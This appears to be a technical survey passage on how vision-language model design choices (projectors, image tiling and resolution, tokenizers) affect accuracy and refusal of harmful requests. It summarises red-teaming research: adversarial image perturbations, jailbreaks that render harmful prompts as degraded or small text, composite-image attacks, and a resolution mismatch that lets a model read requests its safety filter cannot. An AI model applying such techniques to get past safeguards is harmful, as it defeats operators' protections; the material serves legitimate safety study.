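All four designs score within 1.3 points of each other on ScienceQA, the benchmark used to help choose LLaVA's encoder layer. But on VQA-v2, the Q-Former scores more than 11 points below the MLP. Lin and colleagues suspect that the Q-Former had too little training data, since they used 1.23 million examples and InstructBLIP, a well-known Q-Former model, used 130 million.

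The differences between projectors may disappear with more training. *MM1* (2024) compared averaging, the C-Abstractor and a query-based projector, and found very similar results after instruction tuning when all three produced 144 vectors. Image resolution and the number of vectors mattered more than the type of projector. The benchmarks may also hide differences. *Matryoshka Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that about nine vectors per image are enough for most benchmarks built from natural scenes, whereas reading documents takes 144 to 576, so most natural-scene benchmarks are a poor test of what a projector discards.

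Developers have moved toward the MLP. The first *Qwen-VL* (2023) used learned queries to condense each image to 256 vectors. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describe later models in the family that join the features of each two-by-two block of patches and pass them through a two-layer MLP. This produces one vector for every four patches, so the number of vectors still grows with the size of the image. The stated reasons are computational cost and flexibility.

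### How the designs respond to perturbed images

*The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the projector affects security. The paper calls a projector compressed if it returns a small fixed number of vectors, as the Q-Former does. It classes an MLP as uncompressed, even if the MLP follows a step that merges patches, because the MLP's output remains proportional to its input.

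They asked LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP models 2,000 questions from VQA-v2 about ordinary photographs. They then repeated the questions with altered versions of the photographs, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. One set of alterations was designed to disrupt the encoder's output and the other to disrupt the projector's. The table gives VQA scores out of 100.

| Model | Projector | Ordinary images | Aimed at the encoder | Aimed at the projector |
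|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MLP | 77.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | MLP | 78.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Q-Former | 75.5 | 44.9 | 41.5 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | Q-Former | 68.2 | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | Q-Former | 72.4 | 43.5 | 34.2 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL | Q-Former | 71.9 | 43.6 | 31.0 |

Zhang and colleagues reason that if aiming at the projector does more damage than aiming at the encoder, the projector has added a weakness. Aiming at the projector did more damage in all four InstructBLIP models but in neither LLaVA model. A second method of computing the alterations gave the same pattern.

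An attacker could exploit the extra weakness without exact knowledge of the target. Alterations computed with the Q-Former of a sibling model, or with one the researchers trained themselves, also did more damage than those aimed at the encoder. Images optimized to elicit harmful answers rarely transfer between models, but making a model answer wrongly is an easier goal.

A Q-Former also passes on far fewer vectors than an MLP, which could have been the cause. To check this, Zhang and colleagues averaged LLaVA-1.5-7B's image vectors over two-by-two and four-by-four blocks of patches.

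| Image vectors | Ordinary images | Aimed at the encoder | Aimed at the projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| 144 | 76.0 | 68.6 | 69.2 |
| 36 | 73.1 | 66.7 | 67.3 |

When the alterations targeted the encoder, the model lost 6.4 points with 36 vectors, about as many as a Q-Former returns, and 8.0 points with all 576. Alterations that targeted the projector still did less damage than those that targeted the encoder. A small number of vectors is therefore not enough to make a model fragile.

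Averaging may be less harmful than most ways of reducing the number of image vectors, though, because every patch still contributes and disturbances that point in different directions partly cancel. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) studied methods that compress the image vectors of finished models to save computation, and found that vulnerability rose as the models kept fewer vectors. Its attacks targeted the compression itself, so this finding is compatible with the averaging result. A Q-Former with several hundred queries would complete the test by changing only the number of queries while keeping the design.

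### How much of the gap belongs to the projector

LLaVA and InstructBLIP differ in more than their projectors. InstructBLIP uses a different encoder (ViT-g/14), smaller images (224 by 224 pixels) and different training data. Its instruction tuning updated only the Q-Former, while LLaVA's updated the language model as well as the projector. Any of these differences could affect how well a model tolerates disturbed features.

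Most of the gap between the two 7-billion-parameter models appears even when only the encoder is attacked. Under those alterations, LLaVA loses 8.0 points and InstructBLIP loses 30.6. That difference of 22.6 is about 87% of the 26.0-point difference found when each model is tested with whichever alteration hurts it more. The Q-Former may still contribute to the gap, because disturbed features pass through it and it may amplify the disturbance, but a more fragile encoder would produce the same numbers.

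The Q-Former's own contribution also varies widely. When the second method targeted the projector instead of the encoder, InstructBLIP-7B lost another 3.4 points and the FlanT5-XXL version lost another 30. The two models have the same projector architecture and type of encoder but different language models and separately trained weights, so the projector's architecture alone can't explain the ninefold difference.

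The two families are also not strictly equivalent on benchmarks. A difference of 1.8 points on 2,000 questions would fail an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, Liu and colleagues report 58.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 50.1% for InstructBLIP-7B. A builder who ran both benchmarks would have had reason to prefer LLaVA even without a security test.

The comparison within each model still holds. In these InstructBLIP models, the Q-Former is a better target for an attacker than the encoder, but in these LLaVA models, the MLP is not. One likely reason is that an MLP passes on nearly everything, so disrupting its input has much the same effect as disrupting its output, whereas a Q-Former discards most of its input and an attacker can concentrate on the part it keeps. This is a reason for caution with Q-Formers where wrong answers about images are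 dangerous. Zhang and colleagues strongly recommend uncompressed projectors for all high-security settings, but supporting that recommendation would require a controlled comparison.

None of these results concerns refusal. A model that mistakes a bus for a truck in an altered photograph may still refuse every harmful request.

### What adding vision does to refusal

Adding a projector usually involves a round of training that also changes the language model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of that training in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*. They started from LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, including its MLP projector. Before training, they removed every example that a text classifier or an image detector marked as unsafe.

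Refusal still deteriorated. The average attack success rate on typed requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, as judged by Llama Guard 3. On requests with images, it reached 96.2%. The model also refused fewer harmless but alarming-sounding questions, down from 68.0% to 19.6%, so part of what it lost was excessive caution. Its average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and multilingual tasks was 51.4% both before and after, so anyone who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the change. Starting from Vicuna gave a similar result, with attack success on typed requests rising from 11.6% to 58.7%.

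The typed requests include no image, so the projector plays no part in the answers, and the damage these tests reveal must lie in the language model's own weights. Lee and colleagues traced some of it to layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to recognizing harmful requests. In a separate comparison, freezing those layers during training lowered attack success on typed requests from 58.6% to 41.3%, while freezing the layers below or above them did not help. With images, the rate fell only from 97.3% to 91.5%.

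Projectors in released models are hard to compare because the models may also differ in whether the language model was trained. If a builder freezes the language model and trains only a Q-Former, the model's responses to text-only requests don't change. The LLaVA recipe trains the language model, which can weaken its refusals even when no image is present. The Q-Former model might therefore refuse more text-only requests, but the cause would be the frozen language model rather than the projector. A builder could also freeze the language model while training an MLP.

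Safety data can outweigh the choice of projector. When Lee and colleagues mixed safety examples with images into the visual training, attack success fell from 96.2% to 3.1% with images, but only to 44.8% on typed requests. Training on the safety examples after the visual training brought both rates to 0.7%, but the model then refused 73.2% of the harmless questions. It also scored 2% on a benchmark of two-choice questions, where guessing would give 50%, so it was probably refusing or answering in the wrong format. Averaging this cautious model's weights with those of a more capable one kept both attack success rates below 1% and restored most of the lost accuracy.

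### When an image accompanies the request

Images can weaken refusal further. *MMAligner* (2026) found that refusal of unsafe inputs fell by an average of 31.61% in four open models when the inputs included images, and that LLaVA refused fewer than 5% of these inputs. When the models failed to refuse, only 1% to 16% of their responses were off topic, so misunderstanding the input does not explain most of the failures.

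*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) offers an explanation based on Qwen2-VL. It argues that signs of danger in an image aren't mapped to the region of the language model's internal space that represents unsafe content, and that they fade from layer to layer. It concludes that the language model still has the necessary safety knowledge. That may be true of Qwen2-VL, but the results on typed requests show that LLaVA-style training can damage the language model as well.

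Adding a blank image can make newer models either more or less cautious. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports a clear shift in 17 of 22 model settings, toward more refusal in ten and less in seven. When the researchers blocked later positions in the text from using the image vectors, all or part of the shift disappeared in most of the models they tested, so the projector's vectors cause at least some of it.

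The type of projector doesn't determine whether an image raises or lowers a model's refusal rate. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, a harmful image made Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuse less often, while any image raised the refusal rate of Qwen3-VL-2B from 85.6% to between 88% and 99%. Both models use a projector that merges blocks of four patches and has a two-layer MLP, although the models differ in size, encoder and training.

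### The distance between image and text vectors

Image and text vectors usually occupy separate regions of a language model's internal space, a separation called the modality gap. A wide gap may weaken refusal for the same reason that features from an unfamiliar encoder layer might. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) tested this hypothesis in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*.

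They measured the gap with the modality integration rate,

MIR = log Σₖ FID(*vₖ*, *tₖ*),

where *vₖ* and *tₖ* are the sets of image and text vectors at layer *k* of the language model, after rescaling and the removal of outliers. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, grows as the averages and the spreads of the two sets diverge.

Across five models, the final unsafe rate (the share of responses that a judge model labeled harmful) had a correlation of 0.78 with the gap after caption training and 0.71 with the gap after instruction tuning. This is weak evidence, because a correlation across five models has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and two of the five started from the same trained projector.

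An intervention is more convincing. Yang and colleagues retrained three models with a penalty, called ReGap, on the distance between image and text vectors. The projector learns by minimizing

*L* = *L*(caption) + α · (1/*mn*) Σₐ Σ_b ‖*vₐ* − *t_b*‖²,

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of image and text vectors in an example, and α keeps the penalty from swamping the caption loss. The architecture and the training data stay the same.

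In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average unsafe rate fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. Vicuna, the original language model, had a rate of 12.4% on the same requests without images. Nearly all of the improvement came from harmful typed requests paired with images. For requests with related photographs from the web, the rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0%. On FigStep, which presents the harmful request as a picture of text, it fell only from 59.0% to 58.8%. The average score on ten capability benchmarks fell from 49.6% to 48.5%, with a 2.6-point drop on TextVQA.

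This result comes closest to showing that the projector can change safety behavior while most benchmark scores stay close, but it concerns how builders train a projector, not which design they choose. The 5.6-point improvement for LLaVA is also modest compared with the differences that random seeds can produce, and Yang and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated training runs. However, the unsafe rate fell by 8.9 points in ShareGPT4V, which has the LLaVA architecture but different data, and by 24.3 points in MiniGPT-4, which has a Q-Former, and three improvements are harder to attribute to chance than one. The MiniGPT-4 result needs some caution because that model was too weak to follow instructions on two of the three safety benchmarks and has no reported capability scores.

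It is also unclear whether the smaller gap made the models safer. For a fixed set of text vectors, the penalty equals the squared distance from each image vector to the average text vector, plus a constant. It therefore pulls all the image vectors toward a single point, and only the caption loss keeps them apart. The model may refuse more often because images have less influence on it, which would be consistent with the drop in TextVQA performance. Applying the penalty to the language model's first three layers or its last layer instead of its input helped on one set of images and hurt on another.

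Changing the encoder worked about as well. When Yang and colleagues replaced CLIP with versions trained to resist altered images, LLaVA's unsafe rate fell to around 44%. Combining such an encoder with ReGap lowered it to about 33.5%. If the encoder matters this much to LLaVA's safety, the different encoders in LLaVA and InstructBLIP seriously confound the comparison of their projectors.

Other work suggests that the gap involves more than one problem and that no single remedy would fix it. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) finds that image vectors carry much more meaning at the input than text vectors, so the language model builds up the meaning of the text in its early layers and uses the image later. Moving the two sets of vectors closer together would not necessarily change that order. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap's effects depend on the task.

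### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have retrained the same model with different projectors and measured refusal. Lin and colleagues retrained the projectors but tested only capability and training time. Yang and colleagues tested safety but kept each model's projector design. It is therefore unknown whether an MLP or a Q-Former leads to more reliable refusal.

The experiment could reuse the setup of Lin and colleagues with a language model that already refuses harmful requests, and train each projector both with that model frozen and with it tuned, to separate the two effects. On eight Nvidia A800 processors, their MLP took 15.5 hours to train and their C-Abstractor 9.2 hours, so three tuned runs of each would take about three days. If the runs varied by 2.1 points, as those in the 150-model experiment did after pretraining, the difference between the two averages would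 have a standard error of about 1.7 points.

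## The choice of image resolution and tiling

With an MLP projector, the number of image vectors grows with the size of the image that reaches the encoder. The preprocessor, the program that prepares images for the encoder, determines that size and whether the encoder processes the image whole or in pieces. Operators can often change these settings in a finished model to save computation.

### Three ways to prepare an image

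Fixed resizing scales every image to the same size. LLaVA-1.5 uses 336 × 336 pixels, which gives (336/14)² = 576 tokens with 14-pixel patches. A 1,344-pixel square image shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, so letters 24 pixels high become 6 pixels high.

Tiling keeps more detail. To split the same image two by two, the preprocessor resizes it to 672 pixels and cuts it into four 336-pixel tiles, which leaves the letters 12 pixels high. Because the encoder processes each tile without the others, many designs add an overview, a copy of the whole image shrunk to the size of one tile. The four tiles and the overview make 5 × 576 = 2,880 tokens. In general, take a square image *L* pixels wide with letters *h* pixels high, a grid of *g* by *g* tiles, an encoder input of *s* pixels and patches of *p* pixels. Then

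tokens = (*g*² + 1)(*s*/*p*)² and letter height = *hgs*/*L*.

Doubling the height of the letters therefore takes four times as many tiles.

Native-resolution encoding avoids cutting the image into tiles because the encoder accepts grids of different shapes and sizes and processes the whole image in one pass, usually up to a maximum number of pixels. The table compares the methods on the 1,344-pixel image.

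| Method | Image tokens | Letter height |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed resizing to 336 pixels | 576 | 6 pixels |
| Two-by-two tiles and overview | 2,880 | 12 pixels (6 in the overview) |
| Four-by-four tiles and overview | 9,792 | 24 pixels (6 in the overview) |
| Native resolution | 1,764 | 24 pixels |

The last row assumes one token for each 32-by-32-pixel block, as in Qwen3-VL, whose projector merges neighboring patches. Without merging, native resolution would also need thousands of tokens.

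InternVL models split an image into a grid of tiles, and the grid depends more on the image's shape than on its size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang et al., 2026) reports that the preprocessor selects the grid of at most twelve tiles whose proportions best match the image, using area only to break ties. It then stretches the image to fill the grid with 448-pixel tiles, each of which becomes 256 tokens. A small 4:3 photograph gets the same four-by-three grid as a large one, so enlarging it adds tokens but no detail. When the image size was raised from 224 to 2,048 pixels, InternVL's tile count stayed the same for 70.2% of questions. The same increase raised the number of tokens 34- to 88-fold in QwenVL models, which use native resolution.

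### What tiling does to capability

Jacquin de Margerie, Roger and Rish (2025), in *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning*, trained five versions of a LLaVA-style model that differed only in how they split images. They reimplemented the method of Monkey, an earlier tiling model, with a different encoder and language model. The table gives each version's scores, including those on LLaVA-Bench, which grades open-ended answers.

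| Design | ScienceQA (images) | GQA | TextVQA | LLaVA-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 71.3 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 58.4 | 78.6 |
| 2×2 tiles | 73.5 | 50.8 | 39.8 | 28.6 | 81.9 |
| 2×2 tiles and overview | 78.2 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 30.6 | 81.5 |
| 3×3 tiles | 66.1 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| 3×3 tiles and overview | 80.2 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 29.8 | 77.0 |

Using only two-by-two tiles raised the ScienceQA score from 71.3% to 73.5%, but Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues trained each design once, so a gain this small could be chance. The TextVQA score fell by 13 points, although tiling is supposed to help models read small text. Adding the overview recovered 10 of those points, even though its letters are no larger than those in the whole-image design. Cutting up the image, rather than letter size, therefore seems to cause the tiled model's trouble with text. The researchers suspect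 that simply joining the tiles' vectors end to end works poorly when text is scattered across an image.

A builder comparing the whole-image design with two-by-two tiles and an overview would find their scores within one point of each other on GQA. The tiled design scored higher on ScienceQA and POPE, but only about half as much as the whole-image design on LLaVA-Bench. None of these benchmarks measures refusal, though LLaVA-Bench comes closest because the model has to write a full answer. The paper links to all five trained models, so someone could add a refusal test without training anything, although their language model may refuse too rarely for differences to show.

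Among native-resolution models, the benefit of more tokens is gradual. Zhao and colleagues modeled the share of wrong answers as

*L* = *e* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*R*^β,

where *N* is the size of the language model, *R* is the number of image tokens, and *e* is the error that remains however large both become. For QwenVL models, the median β was 0.17, so halving the number of tokens raises the last term by only about 12%. If that term accounts for 10 points of error, the loss is a little over one point, and the cheaper setting could pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. Halving the tokens also shrinks every letter by a factor of √2, however. Letters 8 pixels high drop to 5.7 pixels, which may be enough to make them illegible. An average over many kinds of questions can hide the loss of all the text near that limit.

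### Two hypotheses about refusal

Resolution could change refusal by changing what the model can read. Suppose a picture contains a harmful request as text. The attack success rate is then

(share of requests read) × (share answered among those read).

If a model that resizes every image to a fixed size can read 20% of the harmful requests written in images and answers half of those, its attack success rate is 10%. If a model that tiles images can read 95% and answers a fifth of those, its rate is 19%. The tiled model looks less safe by this measure, although it refuses 80% of the requests it can read and the other model refuses only 50%. Better legibility can also increase refusals when the danger is apparent only from a label in the picture.

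Tiling could also affect refusal by dividing content. In the encoder, a patch exchanges information only with patches in its own tile. Suppose a line of text runs across the top of an image split two by two, and the designers join the tokens tile by tile. The left half of the line falls within the first 24 tokens, and the right half begins at token 577. If the encoder had processed the 672-pixel image whole, the two halves would have been adjacent. The language model can still connect them, and the overview shows the whole line in smaller letters. But if refusal depends on recognizing a harmful phrase, splitting the phrase could weaken refusal.

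Both ideas are hypotheses, and they make different predictions. If refusals depend on legibility, they should change with the accuracy of the model's transcriptions, wherever the tile boundaries fall. If refusals depend on how tiles divide the text, moving a boundary should change them even when letter size and transcription accuracy stay the same.

### Letter size and attack success

The available evidence on legibility comes from changing the images while leaving each model's preprocessor unchanged. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) presented 1,000 adversarial prompts as text in 1,024-pixel images and varied the type size. The table gives attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4o.

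| Type size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 16 pixels | 6.0% | 17.4% | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed prompt | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Attack success rose steeply up to a type size of about 10 pixels and then leveled off, which is consistent with the models being able to read nearly everything above that size. Type size includes the space above and below the letters, so capitals in 8-pixel type are only about 6 pixels high. The 6-pixel letters in the earlier example would therefore already be partly legible, and enlarging them to 12 pixels should make only a modest difference. Letters 16 pixels high in the original would go from 4 pixels to 8 with the same design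 change, which covers the range where attack success rose most steeply.

Image quality affects how often a model answers the harmful requests it can read, so legibility can't fully explain the effect of resolution. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) rendered 770 harmful prompts as images at nine resolutions. Attack success was close to zero when the text was illegible, highest when it was degraded but readable, and lower again when it was sharp. At the resolution where it was most vulnerable, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still transcribe 92% of the characters, and it answered 42.9% of the prompts. It answered none of them when they were given as typed text.

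Balakrishnan and colleagues saw no clear decline in attack success at larger text sizes, but they may not have tested large enough text to see one. Their largest type was 28 pixels, while the sharpest text in Song and colleagues' study was about 38 pixels. Song and colleagues also wrapped their prompts in a role-play story, which made the effect of degrading the text much larger. For Qwen3-VL, attack success rose from 35.1% to 67.4% with the story, but only from 3.1% to 11.7% without it.

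Sharp images produce more tokens, which could have explained the better refusals. To check, Song and colleagues added blank space to the degraded images until they produced as many tokens as the sharp ones. The attack success rate against Qwen3-VL barely changed, at 69.4%, so the number of tokens did not explain the difference.

Their own explanation is that deciphering the text uses up capacity the model would otherwise use to check for harm. In support, they trained simple classifiers to detect harmful text from the model's internal state. The classifiers detected harm in sharp images from early layers, but in degraded images only from deeper layers. Another possible explanation is that degraded text produces features that safety training never covered, as an unfamiliar encoder layer might. Song and colleagues reject this second explanation because degraded and sharp images overlap in a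 two-dimensional plot of the model's internal states. But such a plot discards most of the information, so it can't show whether the explanation is right.

Their remedy fits either explanation. They instructed the models to transcribe the text, then judge whether it was harmful before responding. Qwen3-VL's attack success rate fell from about 67% to 4%, and the models refused none of 300 harmless questions about documents. Responses became about twice as long.

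### More tokens with nothing to read

Blank images contain nothing to read, so they separate the effect of image size from that of legibility. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* varied the size and number of blank images, giving image inputs of 194 to 4,160 tokens. It converted the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests into positions on a standard normal curve, then averaged the two changes to get a shift in standard deviations. A negative shift means the model refuses less.

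In the 15 model settings where a blank image had a clear effect, changing the image's size never reversed the shift. In 11 of the 12 settings that allowed an image smaller than the standard one, the smallest image produced at least 77% of the standard image's shift. The largest and smallest images still produced clearly different shifts in six of the 15 settings. For MiMo-VL without its reasoning mode, the shift grew from −0.74 with 254 tokens to −1.22 with 4,017. For requests that the model would otherwise refuse half the time, those shifts correspond to refusal rates of 23% and 11%.

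One of the models, InternVL3.5-8B, splits images into tiles. Its blank images took 259, 1,283 and 3,331 tokens, which match one, five and thirteen encoded squares of 256 tokens each, plus three marker tokens. Without reasoning, the shifts were −0.21, −0.43 and −0.25, so the effect did not grow steadily with the number of tiles. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (2026) also finds that the number of image tokens matters less than one might expect, because discarding them at random preserved safety while discarding them selectively weakened it.

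These tests used the developers' preprocessors unchanged. An operator who lowers the tile limit of a trained model may get similar results, provided the model's training included small grids. Retraining with a lower limit could still give different results.

### Tiles that belong to the picture

Some attack studies use "tiles" to mean parts of the picture itself. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) studied composite pictures made of several smaller ones, a few of which showed text from the harmful request. The model's preprocessor then handled the composite like any other image. The number of parts in a picture does not determine how many tiles the encoder receives, and a picture with twelve parts may reach it as a single square.

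In early results, attacks seemed to work better with more image parts. On Gemma-3-4B, the attack success rate was 16.0% with one part, 19.5% with four and 61.7% with twelve. But Chen and colleagues found that only the twelve-part version included the parts with the request's text, so either the number of parts or the visibility of the request could have caused the increase.

In a corrected test, every picture showed the same request text and had twelve parts, nine of which contained one, three or nine different images. Attack success on Gemma-3-4B was 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%, respectively. On Qwen3-VL-8B it rose from 18.5% to 22.0%, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.25). The test could detect only effects of at least about 6 to 10 percentage points. It also varied the number of different images but not the number of parts, so Chen and colleagues leave open whether the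 number of parts matters.

Attack success rates differed more between two image versions with different padding and borders. Gemma-3-4B's rate was 0.60 when the smaller images sat on white backgrounds and 0.41 when the researchers forced them into squares, a gap of 0.19. White pixels made up 84% of the first composite and 33% of the second. The two versions also used different resampling methods, and the comparison used only one response per prompt. Two judges disagreed by up to 0.18 in other comparisons, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

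The choice between white padding and stretching resembles a difference between preprocessors, since LLaVA-1.5's adds blank bars and InternVL's stretches the image. But Chen and colleagues changed the pictures themselves, and Gemma's preprocessor treated both versions the same way. The gap is a reason to test padding as a default by using the same images and changing only the preprocessor's setting.

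The paper also measured the height of the request text after preprocessing. It was 318 pixels for Qwen3-VL-8B but 137 for Gemma-3-4B, which resizes every image to an 896-pixel square. A text-recognition program could still read most of the text at both sizes, but smaller text in the same file could be legible to only one of the models.

### When the filter and the model receive different images

Resizing discards information, so different pictures can become the same input. For example, averaging two neighboring pixels with brightness levels of 40 and 60 gives the same result as averaging two with levels of 50. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) produced pairs of images that have different correct answers at full size but become bit-for-bit identical after a model's preprocessing. They succeeded for 17 of the 20 preprocessor configurations they examined.

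The original tests used verifiers, which are models that check another model's reasoning, but the argument applies to any system that receives only the resized image. If two images need different answers but become identical after resizing, the system must respond to both in the same way, so it can do no better than chance on that pair. If a fraction κ of pairs collide like this, accuracy can't exceed 1 − κ/2, which is 95% when κ is 10%. Exact collisions are presumably rare among ordinary pictures, but resizing can easily erase a line of small print.

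Such losses can distort a refusal test, because people label the full-size image while the model receives the processed one. *Text2VLM* (2025), which turns text-only safety datasets into tests with images, reports that preprocessing in open models can severely stretch or crop unusually proportioned images of text. An ordinary 1,920-by-1,080 screenshot has a width-to-height ratio of 1.78, but the closest ratio among InternVL's grids is 2, so letters lose about 11% of their height relative to their width.

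The test's own software may also resize images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* shrank any image longer than 1,024 pixels before passing it to the model's preprocessor. This makes the inputs more uniform but removes some of the differences between designs that appear only with larger images. A contrastive test of resolution should therefore start from the original files and record the size at which each model receives them.

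Many operators place a safety filter in front of the model, and the two may resize images differently. Suppose both initially shrink every image to 336 pixels. Letters 16 pixels high in a 1,344-pixel screenshot reach both at 4 pixels, and neither can read them. The operator then switches the model to two-by-two tiles to improve its benchmark scores. The model now receives the letters at 8 pixels while the filter still receives them at 4, so the model may read a request that the filter can't. Tests of the filter alone would show no change. Attackers can exploit such mismatches.

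A filter that inspects the full-size image may needlessly block it because of text that the model could not have read. Giving the filter the same tiles and overview as the model removes the difference in letter size, but a filter that scores each tile separately may still miss a request that runs across two of them.

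## The choice of tokenizer

The tokenizer converts the typed part of a request into tokens for the language model, and many builders reuse one from an earlier model. Meta's OPT models, for instance, use OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) observe in *TokSuite* that developers often treat tokenizer design as an afterthought. The choice is hard to reverse because a language model learns a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary.

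### How a tokenizer is built and applied

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts with a sample of text and a vocabulary of single characters or bytes. It merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies these merges in the order it learned them. The result is called the canonical tokenization.

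The sample text therefore affects every later split. A tokenizer that learned its merges from product reviews would split "the newest tent" differently from one that learned them from a guide to campsites in the western United States.

| Sample text | Merges, in order | Resulting tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | th, the, es, est, ne, new | the, new, est, t, e, n, t |
| Campsite guide | th, the, te, ten, tent, we, wes, west | the, n, e, west, tent |

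A model with the campsite tokenizer receives "west" as a token inside "newest" and has to learn from context that "newest" has nothing to do with direction.

Real tokenizers also differ in the rules they apply before merging. Most first split text at spaces, so no token can span two words. GPT-4's rules group digits in threes, while Gemma 2's separate every digit. Some tokenizers normalize characters first, turning a decorative letter into a plain one. Vocabulary sizes range from 259 entries for ByT5, which uses raw bytes, to about 256,000 for tokenizers meant for many languages.

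The canonical split is only one of the splits a vocabulary allows. With the reviews vocabulary, "new" and "est" each have three valid splits, so "newest" has nine. The number of valid splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, point out that "peng" and "uin" would be equally valid.

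Researchers can test whether the choice of tokenizer affects refusal by pretraining a model with another tokenizer. They can also give a finished model the same text split into tokens in an unusual way, which can show how much its refusals depend on the canonical split. Like changing the encoder layer in a finished model, this inference-time change can't show which default is safer.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

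Altıntaş and colleagues pretrained 14 language models, each with a different off-the-shelf tokenizer. All use the Llama-3.2-1B architecture and were trained for 100,000 steps on about 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were English and 15 billion each were Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. To match the starting weights, the researchers merged all the vocabularies into one list and gave each string a single starting vector, so a token such as "dog" began with the same values in every model that had it.

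The models trained on the same number of tokens but different amounts of text. A tokenizer that splits text more finely needs more tokens for the same passage, so the model with ByT5's tokenizer trained on 100 gigabytes and the one with XGLM's trained on 477.

The test consists of simple multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, which the researchers selected because most of the models answered them correctly. Native speakers then altered the questions in realistic ways, with typos, missing accents or text typed on a foreign keyboard. Robustness is measured by the relative drop,

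(clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / clean accuracy.

The table gives results for half of the models, named after their tokenizers. Styled characters are decorative versions of ordinary letters.

| Tokenizer | Clean accuracy | Average drop | Drop with styled characters | Tokens per Farsi word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 76% | 17% | 51% | 7.74 |
| ByT5 | 80% | 22% | 53% | 7.72 |
| XGLM | 86% | 22% | 11% | 1.36 |
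| Gemma-2 | 86% | 26% | 57% | 1.83 |
| Llama-3.2 | 87% | 26% | 59% | 1.94 |
| Qwen-3 | 88% | 26% | 57% | 2.45 |
| Tekken | 85% | 27% | 54% | 1.92 |

Most of the differences in average drop between tokenizers are small enough to be due to chance. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama-3.2 model from three sets of starting weights, its average drops were 24%, 26% and 27%. Every tokenizer except TokenMonster had an average drop between 22% and 27%. The researchers report that most differences they discuss are statistically significant, but they trained only one model for most tokenizers, so these tests can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from the effect of the training run.

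TokenMonster's model stands out for its smaller drop in accuracy on altered questions, although the tokenizer's vocabulary comes only from English text. The researchers suspect that representing a word the same way wherever it appears helps, whereas many tokenizers use different tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it. But TokenMonster's model also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions. Multiplying that accuracy by the share it kept gives roughly 63% correct on altered questions, compared with 65% for Qwen-3's model.

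The clearest effect of a tokenizer setting is in the column for styled characters. The XGLM and Gemma-2 models differed by only one answer out of 40 on the clean English questions, but styled characters reduced the XGLM model's accuracy by 11% and the Gemma-2 model's by 57%. XGLM's drop was smaller because its tokenizer normalizes decorative letters to plain ones before splitting. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the drop varied only from 58% to 60% across the three Llama-3.2 runs. Forty easy questions can't establish that two models are benchmark-equivalent, but a builder who compared these two only on clean English text would not have seen this difference.

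Noise such as typos and spacing errors lowered performance by an average of 21% in languages other than English, compared with 15% in English. Writing Chinese in Latin letters lowered it by 60%, and doing the same with Farsi lowered it by 55%. A single missing space can change every token in a phrase. Without the space in the Turkish *gün sayısı* ("day count"), mBERT's tokenizer produces "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı", while Llama 3.2's produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı".

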